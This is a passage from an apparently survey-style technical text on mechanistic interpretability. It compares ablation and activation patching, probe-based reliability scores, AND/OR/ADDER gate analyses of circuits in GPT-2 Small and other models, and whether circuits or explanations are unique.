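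Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", when it produces an effect through a route that ordinary inputs don't activate. For example, suppose a small network receives two activations of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four. A researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now classifies the result as A, but only because this hidden unit has become active, so the patch's success reveals nothing about how the network normally recognises A.

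They also show that the harm can stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation gives the answer A if a context variable is below 0.75 but a third answer, C, if it is higher. Ordinary activations don't produce C until the variable is at least 1, so testing only in contexts below 0.75 would miss the difference.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. The network then no longer answers A, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the switch. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and by their formulas the network doesn't classify this average as A. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

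Li and Janson doubt that naturalness is the right standard for internal activations. Each neuron's value is nearly determined by the others in its layer, so almost any intervention creates an impossible combination. They focus instead on spoofing, where a replacement activation passes false information to later layers. This standard allows unnatural values that have the same effect on later layers as the original, but it counts natural values as a problem if they carry false information.

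### Training patches to stay natural

Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the DAS loss. If a patched activation should represent a plural subject in the past tense, they average natural activations with those two properties and call the result h_CL. The extra term is

L_CL = ½‖h_patched − h_CL‖² − ½cos(h_patched, h_CL)

The loss term L_CL is low when the patched activation is close to the average and points in the same direction. A constant ε sets the term's weight in the total loss, εL_CL + L_DAS. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

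A second version compares only the subspaces that hold the variables and leaves out the DAS loss. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, measured by how far one set of points must move to match the other. Accuracy was about the same, at 99.7% with the DAS loss and 99.9% with the new one. The new loss also gave higher accuracy when subspaces were learned on some classes and tested on others, and subspaces with less divergence in training generally did better on this test.

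The evidence for better generalisation comes only from small artificial tasks, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden routes. The method is also easier to apply to transfer than to removal, because we can average natural activations for plural subjects, but no natural activations exist for subjects with no number.

### Scoring the intervention itself

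Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure whether an intervention changes what it is meant to change. They train separate classifiers, called validation probes, to read properties from unaltered activations, and then apply them to the altered ones. Three scores follow, each between 0 and 1:

- Completeness is how close the probe's prediction for the target property comes to the goal. If the intervention should make a subject plural, the goal is a 100% probability of "plural". If it should erase number, the goal is 50:50.
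- Selectivity is how little the probe's predictions for other properties change.
- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S).

The distance between two predictions is the total variation distance, which for two options is the difference in the probability of one of them. The researchers divide each distance by its largest possible value. Suppose that after an attempt to erase number, the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 80%. The distance from 50% is 0.3 and the largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Suppose also that another probe's probability that the distracting noun is plural falls from 70% to 60%. The largest possible change is 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.7 = 0.86. Reliability is then 0.55.

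Taking the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity prevents a high score on one from making up for a very low score on the other. An intervention that changes nothing has a selectivity of 1 and, if the probe assigns probability 1 to the original value, a completeness of 0. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.

This completeness is a property of an intervention, whereas Wang and colleagues use the term for a property of a circuit. It also doesn't measure necessity, because the probes take the altered activation as input and the rest of the model is not run. Reliability combines measures of the intended change and its side effects, rather than of removal and transfer.

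### Erasing compared with reversing

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on subject–verb agreement in BERT, with the distracting noun's number as the other property. INLP and RLACE erase number by removing directions. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. The other three use gradients to change the activation until a non-linear probe predicts the opposite number. The table shows each method's most reliable setting in the last layer.

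| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverse | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverse | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reverse | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The erasing methods had the fewest side effects but left the probe's predictions far from uniform. They were also the least reliable in nearly all the other layers. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's verb predictions.

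Comparing INLP with AlterRep is the most informative because both use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure. Replacing "boy" with "boys" makes a singular subject plural, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither. The probes were therefore never trained on erased activations, and their predictions for them may be unreliable.

If that is right, the low scores may partly reflect the probes and not a failure to remove the information. Erasing a property is also harder than reversing it, because erasure must put the activation almost exactly on the probe's boundary, while reversal can push it any distance past the boundary. The results are good evidence that a reversal is easier to verify than an erasure, but weaker evidence that erasure leaves usable information behind.

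*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its method, HDMI, chooses the change without a probe. It repeatedly moves the activation in the direction that raises the target verb's logit and lowers the original verb's. On the agreement data that Canby and colleagues used, reliability was as follows.

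| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.42 | 0.61 |

HDMI was also the most reliable method on most of the other grammatical tasks, but on one task with Llama it scored 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM. The main comparison includes no erasing method, so it doesn't show whether the gap that Canby and colleagues found exists in these models.

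HDMI's high scores are also weak evidence about mechanism. In the last layer, its direction is the difference between the two verbs' unembedding vectors, so it changes the verb regardless of how the model computed the subject's number. Schiffman found that the unembedding direction was sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

### When the two halves use different values

A joint criterion needs two replacement values, one for the part when testing necessity and one for everything else when testing sufficiency. The max(a, b) and min(a, b) networks show what can happen if these values differ. In these networks, a researcher replaces only a to test whether a is necessary, and only b to test whether a is sufficient.

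| Replacement value | max: a necessary | max: a sufficient | min: a necessary | min: a sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Optimal constant | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If both tests use the same replacement value, a never passes both. But in the max network, a passes both if the value is 1 for necessity and 0 for sufficiency, even though b is an equally good copy. The same happens in the min network with 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency. Swapping the two values in either network makes a fail both tests.

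A damaging replacement generally makes the necessity test easier to pass and the sufficiency test harder. DiscoGP's published comparison uses zeros in both tests, which biases them in opposite directions. The most lenient combination replaces the part with a damaging value and everything else with an optimal constant.

Li and Janson's theorem supports two conclusions that don't depend on the choice of total ablation. If removing a part raises the expected loss substantially under optimal ablation, it also does so under zero, mean and random replacement. If a part can't reproduce the behaviour when everything else is set to its optimal constant, it can't do so under the other three replacements either. Both conclusions hold only if the prompts and loss are the same and gradient descent has found the best constant.

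Many joint losses pair a patch from a source run with removal by zeroing. As in Khemais's formulas, the patch's effect depends on the difference between the subspace's values in two runs, while the effect of zeroing depends on its value in one run. The researcher can make both tests depend on the same difference by replacing the subspace's value in the source run with its value in the base run. If the removal test uses zero instead, failing it doesn't contradict a successful patch, and passing it may show only that the network needs a constant.

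## Does applying both tests settle the disagreements?

Applying both tests often explains why ablation and patching picked out different parts of a network, but it doesn't always settle the disagreement. A part that passes only one test may be one of several copies of a signal, or one of several signals that the network needs together. In both cases it belongs to the mechanism, so failing the other test is no reason to reject it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of these cases, sorting the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate and working out which kinds each test can find.

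### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In this framework, a receiver is a component that takes input from other components, its senders. The gates differ in how the receiver's effect on the output depends on its senders:

- In an AND gate, the receiver has an effect only if all its senders are active.
- In an OR gate, it has its full effect if at least one sender is active.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender adds its own contribution.

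Chen and colleagues built each gate as a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Each head writes 1, except the second head in the ADDER network, which writes 1.5. The sum x then passes through max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and max(0, x) for ADDER.

| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads active | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First head removed | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second head removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
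| Both heads removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AND and OR gates behave like the earlier min(a, b) and max(a, b) networks. Noising one head changes the output of an AND gate but not an OR gate, and denoising one head does the reverse. Either test changes the output of an ADDER gate. Noising can therefore recover complete AND and ADDER gates, and denoising can recover complete OR and ADDER gates.

How much of the remaining gate a method finds depends on how it searches. EAP estimates each edge's effect while all the other edges keep their original values, so with noising it misses both edges of an OR gate. ACDC removes edges one at a time. Once it has removed the first edge of an OR gate, removing the second changes the output, so it keeps the second. Edge pruning, which learns a mask, also keeps just one, because a faithful circuit needs only one and the size limit excludes the other. Which edge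 survives depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in edge pruning. With denoising, the same happens to AND gates.

### A circuit with four edges in question

Chen and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a small circuit:

B₁ = A₁ AND A₂

B₂ = A₃ OR A₄

C = B₁ + B₂

Let each A contribute 1 if its edge is intact and 0 otherwise. With every edge intact, C = 2. For now, the edges from B₁ and B₂ to C stay in place, and a proposed circuit is a subset of the four edges that start at the A's. It is perfectly faithful if it gives C = 2 on its own. It is complete, meaning that the behaviour fails without it, if removing it gives C = 0.

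| Edges in the proposed circuit | C with only these edges | C with these edges removed |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ | 1 | 1 |
| A₃, A₄ | 1 | 1 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The smallest faithful circuit consists of both edges of the AND gate and either edge of the OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit consists of both edges of the OR gate and either edge of the AND gate. Only the full set of four edges is both faithful and complete. In general, the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

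If a researcher tests the four edges one at a time, noising selects A₁ and A₂, and denoising selects A₃ and A₄. Together the two tests find the whole circuit, but no edge passes both. Requiring each edge to pass both tests would therefore reject all four, even though they pass both as a group. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding an edge's two effects, so that either effect alone can qualify the edge.

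Their rule for completeness assumes that every receiver connects directly to the output. This assumption matters in their own example, where removing only the two edges that lead into C also gives C = 0. Those two edges are therefore complete by the removal test, although they include none of the A's.

### Telling the gates apart

An edge is labeled AND if only the noising search includes it in its circuit, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do.

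To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading to the same receiver in GPT-2 Small and measured how much the output changed on indirect object identification. Removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a much larger effect for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. The OR result partly follows from how the label is assigned, since an edge gets it only if the noising search leaves that edge out. The AND result is a better check, because the labels don't directly depend on what happens when both edges are removed.

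The comparison can also mislabel edges if one circuit is larger than the other. If the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit has 60, at least 40 edges will appear only in the noising circuit. Some of these may be ADDER edges that were slightly too weak to be included in the denoising circuit, and the comparison will label them AND.

Chen and colleagues designed two misalignment scores to detect this. The AND score measures how much extra damage removing a second edge does, relative to the same measurement on a smaller part of the AND set. A second removal should make no difference in a true AND gate, so a high score suggests the set contains ADDER edges. The OR score uses the corresponding property of OR gates. With a 100-edge noising circuit, the AND score was high when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and the OR score was high when the denoising circuit was much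 larger. Both scores were acceptable when the circuits were about the same size, so the researchers used roughly equal numbers of edges in their experiments.

Using circuits of equal size creates a different problem. If two circuits have the same number of edges, removing the edges they share leaves the same number in each. Comparing them therefore always gives equal numbers of AND and OR edges, even if the network has more of one than the other. Suppose a network has 50 ADDER edges, 10 AND edges and 40 OR edges. The correct noising circuit has 60 edges and the correct denoising circuit has 90, so two circuits of equal size can't both be correct.

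### Results on GPT-2 Small

Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP and edge pruning with noising alone, with denoising alone and with both. For the combined search, ACDC and EAP add the two effects. Edge pruning trains a mask for each test and averages the two masks, because training one mask on both objectives can make their gradients interfere. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a later year to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and choosing "themselves" or "herself" to agree with a subject. Circuits ranged from 100 to 5,000 edges.

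Removing a combined circuit damaged the model noticeably more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The evidence for DiscoGP lacks this comparison, which shows what the second test adds to an otherwise identical method. The difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts.

Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits, and both were more faithful than denoising circuits. The exception was again EAP, whose noising circuits contain no OR edges and became clearly more faithful when the search included denoising. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that similar faithfulness makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

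Combined circuits also varied less between runs. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For 1,000-edge circuits on indirect object identification, pairs of noising circuits differed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits, by an average of 22 with ACDC, 5 with EAP and 90 with edge pruning. The researchers attribute this gap to the arbitrary choice among OR edges. In edge pruning, though, averaging two separately trained masks may reduce random variation by itself.

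The share of each kind of gate depends on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP found far fewer OR edges, and edge pruning found few AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues explain that methods that rank edges individually underrate gates with several edges. If an AND gate with two edges contributes 0.8 to the output, these methods credit each edge with only 0.4. The proportions are therefore weak evidence about GPT-2 Small itself. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, while AND and OR gates had smaller effects of similar size.

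The components' roles in ACDC's circuit fit the gate labels well. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. For example, the name movers needed input both from induction heads and from the heads that reduce their attention to the repeated name. OR gates nearly always combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed the same later head.

### Do real components behave like gates?

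Chen and colleagues claim that any circuit is a combination of these gates, but real components often have graded effects. Suppose two heads produce an output of min(1, 0.7a + 0.7b), where a and b are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0.7, and restoring a alone raises it from 0 to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5 on the change in output, a passes only the denoising test, so its edge is labeled OR. With a threshold of 0.2, a passes both tests and the label is ADDER.

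Backup behaviour can also arise without an OR gate. As *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues, a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Suppose a head writes 3 units towards the right answer and a later component always subtracts half of that amount. Deleting the head lowers the output by 1.5 instead of 3, which looks like partial repair, although there is no second copy of the signal.

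Running both tests helps distinguish this example from a true backup. Noising and denoising each have an effect of 1.5 here because the later component responds in the same proportion throughout. With a true backup, noising has a smaller effect than denoising.

Gates that feed into other gates are harder to identify. In a network that computes max(min(a, b), min(c, d)), for example, a and b form one route to the answer, and c and d form another. Removing any one unit has no effect because the other route still works, and restoring any one unit has no effect because its partner is missing. All four units therefore fail both tests, although the network uses them.

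ACDC's search does better, but its labels are misleading. If it tests the units in alphabetical order, noising keeps c and d, and denoising keeps b and d. The combined circuit is faithful and complete by the removal test, but it leaves out a. The labels are OR for b, AND for c and ADDER for d, although the four units play equivalent roles.

### Measurements on a pretrained model

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compared patching and ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. Khemais chose four candidate tasks in advance and wrote five prompt pairs for each. Only indirect object identification produced clearly opposite preferences on all five pairs, so the main comparison uses that task.

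For each pair, Khemais used a greedy search to look for up to six attention heads or MLPs that would restore the first prompt's answer when patched into the second. He then ablated the same components by setting them to zero. In the table, recovery is the share of the difference between the two runs that patching restored. The gap is the absolute difference between recovery and the effect of ablation on the first prompt. The last column shows how much of the original difference between the two prompts remained after ablation in both.

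| Names in the prompts | Recovery by patching | Gap between patching and ablation | Difference remaining after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

For Anna and Mike, six heads were enough to transfer the answer completely, but ablating them left about three-quarters of the difference. For the other four pairs, ablation removed most of the difference.

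The two effects can differ even when the tests agree about the circuit. For Mary and John, the logit difference was 8.20 on one prompt and −6.37 on the other, so a complete transfer changes it by 14.57. An ablation that removed all the relevant information might only bring it from 8.20 to zero, which is 56% of that change. If both effects are measured on this scale, even a perfectly necessary and sufficient circuit would then have a gap of 0.44 between them. This is the difference between a contrast and a level in Khemais's dissociation theorem.

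Five pairs are too few to show how common such gaps are. Even a random sample of five, all with gaps of at least 0.2, would be good evidence (at the 95% level) only that such gaps occur in more than about 55% of cases. These pairs weren't a random sample, since they share one model and one task. The search also chose components for their patching effect on the same pair, which favours high recovery but not a large ablation effect. Khemais notes that the theorem gives no target value for the gap and calls the overall result "genuinely mixed".

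The same experiment offers a small test of the gate framework. Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP, so Khemais compared the effect of ablating both with the sum of their separate effects. In an ADDER gate, the two would be equal. In an AND gate, the joint effect would be smaller than the sum, and in an OR gate it would be larger. For Sarah and Tom, the joint effect was 6.6% below the sum. For the other two pairs, it was above the sum by 12.4% and 32.7% of the combined size of the separate effects. These components were therefore closer to ADDER gates than to pure AND or OR gates.

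### Removal and transfer in a protein model

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) ran several tests on one circuit in ESM2-8M, a small model that fills in masked amino acids in proteins. Proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model usually predicts methionine at a masked first position, even if the real sequence starts with something else.

A search for the smallest circuit found two attention heads, one in layer 1 and one in layer 6. The layer-1 head alone produced the methionine prediction in 50% of cases, the layer-6 head alone in 5%, and the two together in 100%. When the researchers added the two heads' outputs without letting the second head use the first one's output, the rate was 15%. The pair is therefore more like an AND gate than an ADDER, because the later head depends on the earlier one's output, although in a pure AND gate neither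 head would work alone.

Ablating components at every position, instead of only at the masked one, changed the circuit. The most common minimal set was then the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4 and the attention block in layer 6. These MLPs help build the representation of a special token at the start of the sequence, which the layer-6 head reads. The first search had left that representation intact, so it couldn't detect that the MLPs were necessary.

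The removal and transfer tests gave conflicting results about the information that earlier heads take from the start token. For the transfer test, the researchers masked an internal position and altered 12 earlier heads to process that position as if it were the first. The table shows how often the model then predicted methionine.

| Information from the start token | Mask at first position | Mask at internal position, with transfer |
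|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 79.3% |
| Removed from the earlier heads | 82.5% | 1.8% |
| Removed from the earlier heads and the layer-6 head | 1.8% | 0% |

The information that earlier heads carry from the start token looks mostly unnecessary at the first position, but it is essential for the transfer to an internal position. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that these heads contribute redundantly. Other signals can presumably make up for the missing information at the real first position, but nothing else marks an internal position as first. The same circuit could therefore produce both results.

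Sufficiency also depended on the definition of the behaviour. The isolated circuit predicted methionine at the first position more strongly than the full model did. But it also predicted methionine at 41% of internal positions, while the full model never did. The circuit is sufficient to predict methionine at the start of a protein, but not to restrict that prediction to the start, which competing circuits do in the full model.

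*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) also uses both tests on one route, in a transformer that produces two-digit answers. The ablation blocks the output positions from attending to one input digit, to find the layers where they depend on it. The patch leaves the route intact but replaces the information it carries with information from another prompt, to see which prompt's answer the model gives.

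### Following gates through training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used gates to follow circuits while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They wanted to know whether a circuit found before training can be used to choose which components to train. As in the earlier study, they found separate masks for noising and denoising and averaged them.

Gate labels show when two tasks make incompatible demands. Suppose one task uses A₁ and another works only if A₁ is inactive. The first task can use A₂ instead if A₁ and A₂ form an OR gate, but the tasks conflict if they form an AND gate. The researchers translated each circuit into logical clauses and used a solver to find the smallest group of clauses that can't all be true. An ADDER gate has no exact equivalent in this logic, so they treated it as OR in one circuit and AND in the other. This choice could affect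 the results considerably because ADDER gates contributed so much to the output in GPT-2 Small.

Circuits changed substantially during training, especially in the attention heads. Training only the 800 components in the original circuit gave no substantial advantage over training 800 random ones. On an arithmetic task, the researchers got better results by selecting components from the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the original circuit's poor performance to its being out of date, not to how they found it. Even so, combining noising with denoising did not make the original circuit useful for choosing which components to train.

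### Four outcomes

If a researcher applies removal and transfer to the same part, there are four possible outcomes. Each is compatible with several mechanisms.

| Outcome | Compatible mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Both pass | The part is the only carrier of the signal. It is one of several carriers whose contributions add up, and its share is large enough to pass. It is a misleading mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. |
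| Transfer only | Another part holds a copy of the signal. A backup takes over after removal. The network already favours the original answer when the signal is missing. |
| Removal only | The network needs another signal as well. The part supplies a constant or general processing that doesn't differ between the prompts. The replacement value disrupts later layers. |
| Neither | The network doesn't use the part for this task. The part belongs to one of several routes and needs a partner on that route. |

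The second and third rows can apply to the same component under different conditions. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares replacing a component's activation with one from another prompt and deleting the activation, to separate components that carry content from those that support the computation in other ways. It reports that a component can switch roles when the task changes to indirect object identification. A component's role therefore also depends on the task, the source prompts and the measure of the output.

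When ablation and patching select different subspaces, the simplest case is that one contains the other. In the max(a, b) network, patching selects a, while ablation selects a and b together. Only the pair passes both tests, so the joint test selects the larger subspace, even though a and b each carry the signal.

If neither subspace contains the other, both may fail the joint test. In Chen and colleagues' four-edge circuit, A₁ passes only the removal test and A₃ passes only the transfer test. The circuit uses both, so it would be a mistake to reject both or to choose only one. The results explain the disagreement by showing that A₁ works only together with another part of the circuit, and that another part can replace A₃. Two different directions can also both pass the two tests, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, and then the joint test gives no reason to prefer either.

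A researcher can learn more by testing the candidates together. For two parts, this takes four runs: one with neither part restored, one with each part restored separately, and one with both. An AND gate gives an effect only when both are restored, an OR gate gives the full effect when either or both are restored, and an ADDER gate gives a larger effect with both than with either alone. Checking every pair would take many runs, since the 364 components in Khemais's search form 66,066 pairs, but checking two rival candidates takes only four. If the two form an OR gate, there is no more reason to say that the network holds the signal in one than in the other.

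## Does passing both tests single out one subspace?

Passing both tests narrows the choice but rarely leaves just one subspace or circuit. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, however, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) suggest that a circuit that is both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique", though they accept that many circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness.

Hanna and colleagues argue briefly that a faithful circuit can leave out important components, including ones that reduce performance, but a complete circuit can't. Two complete circuits could therefore differ only in parts the model doesn't use. They didn't test this, because completeness takes a lot of compute to measure and it is unclear which knockouts to try.

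The argument relies on Wang and colleagues' version of completeness. The test that removes the whole circuit takes less compute but can miss parts that the model uses, so two circuits could both pass it and have little in common.

### Circuits with little in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a search for such circuits in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. By its definition, a model shows circuit non-uniqueness on a task if two different circuits both perform within a tolerance ε of the full model. The non-uniqueness is strong if the two circuits also share few edges. Overlap is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

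The researchers first run DiscoGP, whose loss already rewards fidelity, completeness and small size. They then run it again with an extra term:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e)

E is the set of all edges, R is the set of edges already selected, and σ(l_e) is the probability of keeping edge e. The new search is therefore penalized for every edge it reuses. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, on six kinds of grammatical agreement combined, and on filling in variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

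| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Edge overlap | Edge overlap without the penalty | Component overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| Agreement | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 66.9% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

The researchers also tested these circuits for completeness by removing them. When they removed either circuit for names, GPT-2 Small chose the right name about 46% of the time, close to chance. Across all the tasks, average accuracy after removal was between 40% and 55%. The evidence from Pythia-160M is weaker. Its circuits were 80% to 93% accurate on average, and on one agreement task the model still scored 69% without them.

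If completeness means that the model fails without the circuit, these results contradict the uniqueness claim, at least for edges. But Wang and colleagues defined completeness as agreement between the circuit and the model under every further knockout. The researchers didn't run that test, so the results don't contradict the claim under that definition.

They also found varying circuits with ACDC, EAP and edge pruning, but report no removal results for them, so those circuits are evidence only about faithfulness. In edge pruning, how much the circuits overlapped depended heavily on the training target. When the loss rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits for names had an overlap of 6.4%. When it rewarded matching the full model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. A stricter standard of faithfulness can therefore make circuits more alike without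 any removal test.

The paper's theorem about non-uniqueness covers only faithfulness too. It treats a circuit's effect on the logits as a sum of contributions from its edges. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, some circuits must have nearly the same effect as each other. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that these circuits also agree with the full model.

The guarantee is also limited to small datasets. The proof counts one edge per attention head or MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 Small. If each logit can take 1,000 distinguishable values, the proof guarantees a match on at most 15 logits, or about seven prompts with two possible answers each. Counting finer connections would raise that limit.

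### A small shared core

Two almost separate circuits can both pass the removal test, which seems odd. The two circuits for names have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96. Removing the first makes the model fail, even though 93% of the second remains and the second can do the task by itself. The shared edges might be vital to both circuits, or the second circuit might work only when everything else is set to zero, because the rest of the model interferes with it.

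There is good evidence that the shared edges matter. When the researchers searched for circuits 20 times with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Each circuit had about 930 of the model's 32,491 edges, and 20 random sets of that size would be expected to have no edge common to all of them. The 20 circuits also covered only 7,382 edges between them, compared with about 14,300 for random sets. The researchers, however, take the small number of edges common to all 20 circuits as evidence against a common mechanism.

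The model is over 90% accurate with only the 11 edges and near chance without them. The 11 edges therefore pass both tests, although the circuits that contain them are about 80 times larger. The circuits may differ mostly in edges that contribute little. The researchers acknowledge that the extra edges may be noise.

Within this core, they found three edges that reach 86.7% accuracy. The first runs from the input to the first MLP, the second from that MLP to attention head 10.7, and the third from that head to the output. The second edge supplies only the head's value input, which determines what the head writes but not where it attends. The table shows the full model's accuracy after they removed some of these edges.

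| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The three-edge circuit passes the removal test but is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition. Removing any one edge from the circuit leaves no path from input to output, so the circuit can't do the task, whereas removing the same edge from the full model has almost no effect.

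This circuit may not work the way the model does. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, head 10.7 is one of the negative heads, which lower the scores of names they attend to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head can't attend selectively and should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The repeated name appears twice, so the head would lower that name's score more, leaving the other name with the higher score. If so, the circuit succeeds through a shortcut that depends on zero ablation.

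*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also argues that the three edges aren't indispensable. With these edges forbidden, DiscoGP couldn't find an accurate circuit for the full task, but it could when the researchers trained on each order of the names separately. However, fixing the order changes the task, because the right answer is then always the first name or always the second, and a circuit can succeed without detecting which name appears twice.

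### Many circuits or one mechanism?

Two circuits can also differ because a search has found two versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the words in a task but not the task itself. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control group that mixed the bands.

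One study used ACDC to find 75 circuits, three for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to no more than 0.44% in the other six. In the four larger models, every circuit also kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. These circuits passed both tests, but their edges varied considerably. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same condition.

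The differences between circuits had little effect on their performance. A circuit found with one sample of words did about as well on another sample from the same band. Edges found in only one condition had zero accuracy on their own. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy rose almost as much for the other conditions as for the one where ACDC had found them. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

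As a check, they trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and to recall a memorised answer when given another. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that these two rules used different components, the same analysis found a clear difference. The last row of the table shows how much condition-specific edges help other conditions, as a share of how much they help their own.

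| | Copying words of different frequencies | Copying or recalling |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap within a condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Benefit to other conditions | 81% to 97% | −6% |

This check shows that the method can distinguish rules that give different answers, but not that it can distinguish mechanisms that give the same answer, since each mechanism would work on the other's prompts. The shared edges are stronger evidence for a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results can't settle whether the model holds redundant mechanisms or ACDC finds different subgraphs of one computation. To find out, a researcher would have to remove several of the circuits together.

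A second experiment used subject–verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The circuits differed again, but edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of their accuracy. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to below 1%, meaning the model almost always chose the wrong verb between "is" and "are". The replacement activations therefore probably carried the opposite number, so removing a circuit reversed the number information more than it erased it.

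These findings may not extend to the circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which share far fewer edges because the search penalised overlap. Nobody has run the same transfer tests on them. Their components overlap much more than their edges do, so whether there are two circuits or one also depends on whether a researcher compares edges or components. This choice had a large effect in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments. When they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, the accuracy of the core common to all conditions rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

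### Is any explanation unique?

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one for a fixed behaviour that meets a given set of criteria.

They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found that:

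- several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error
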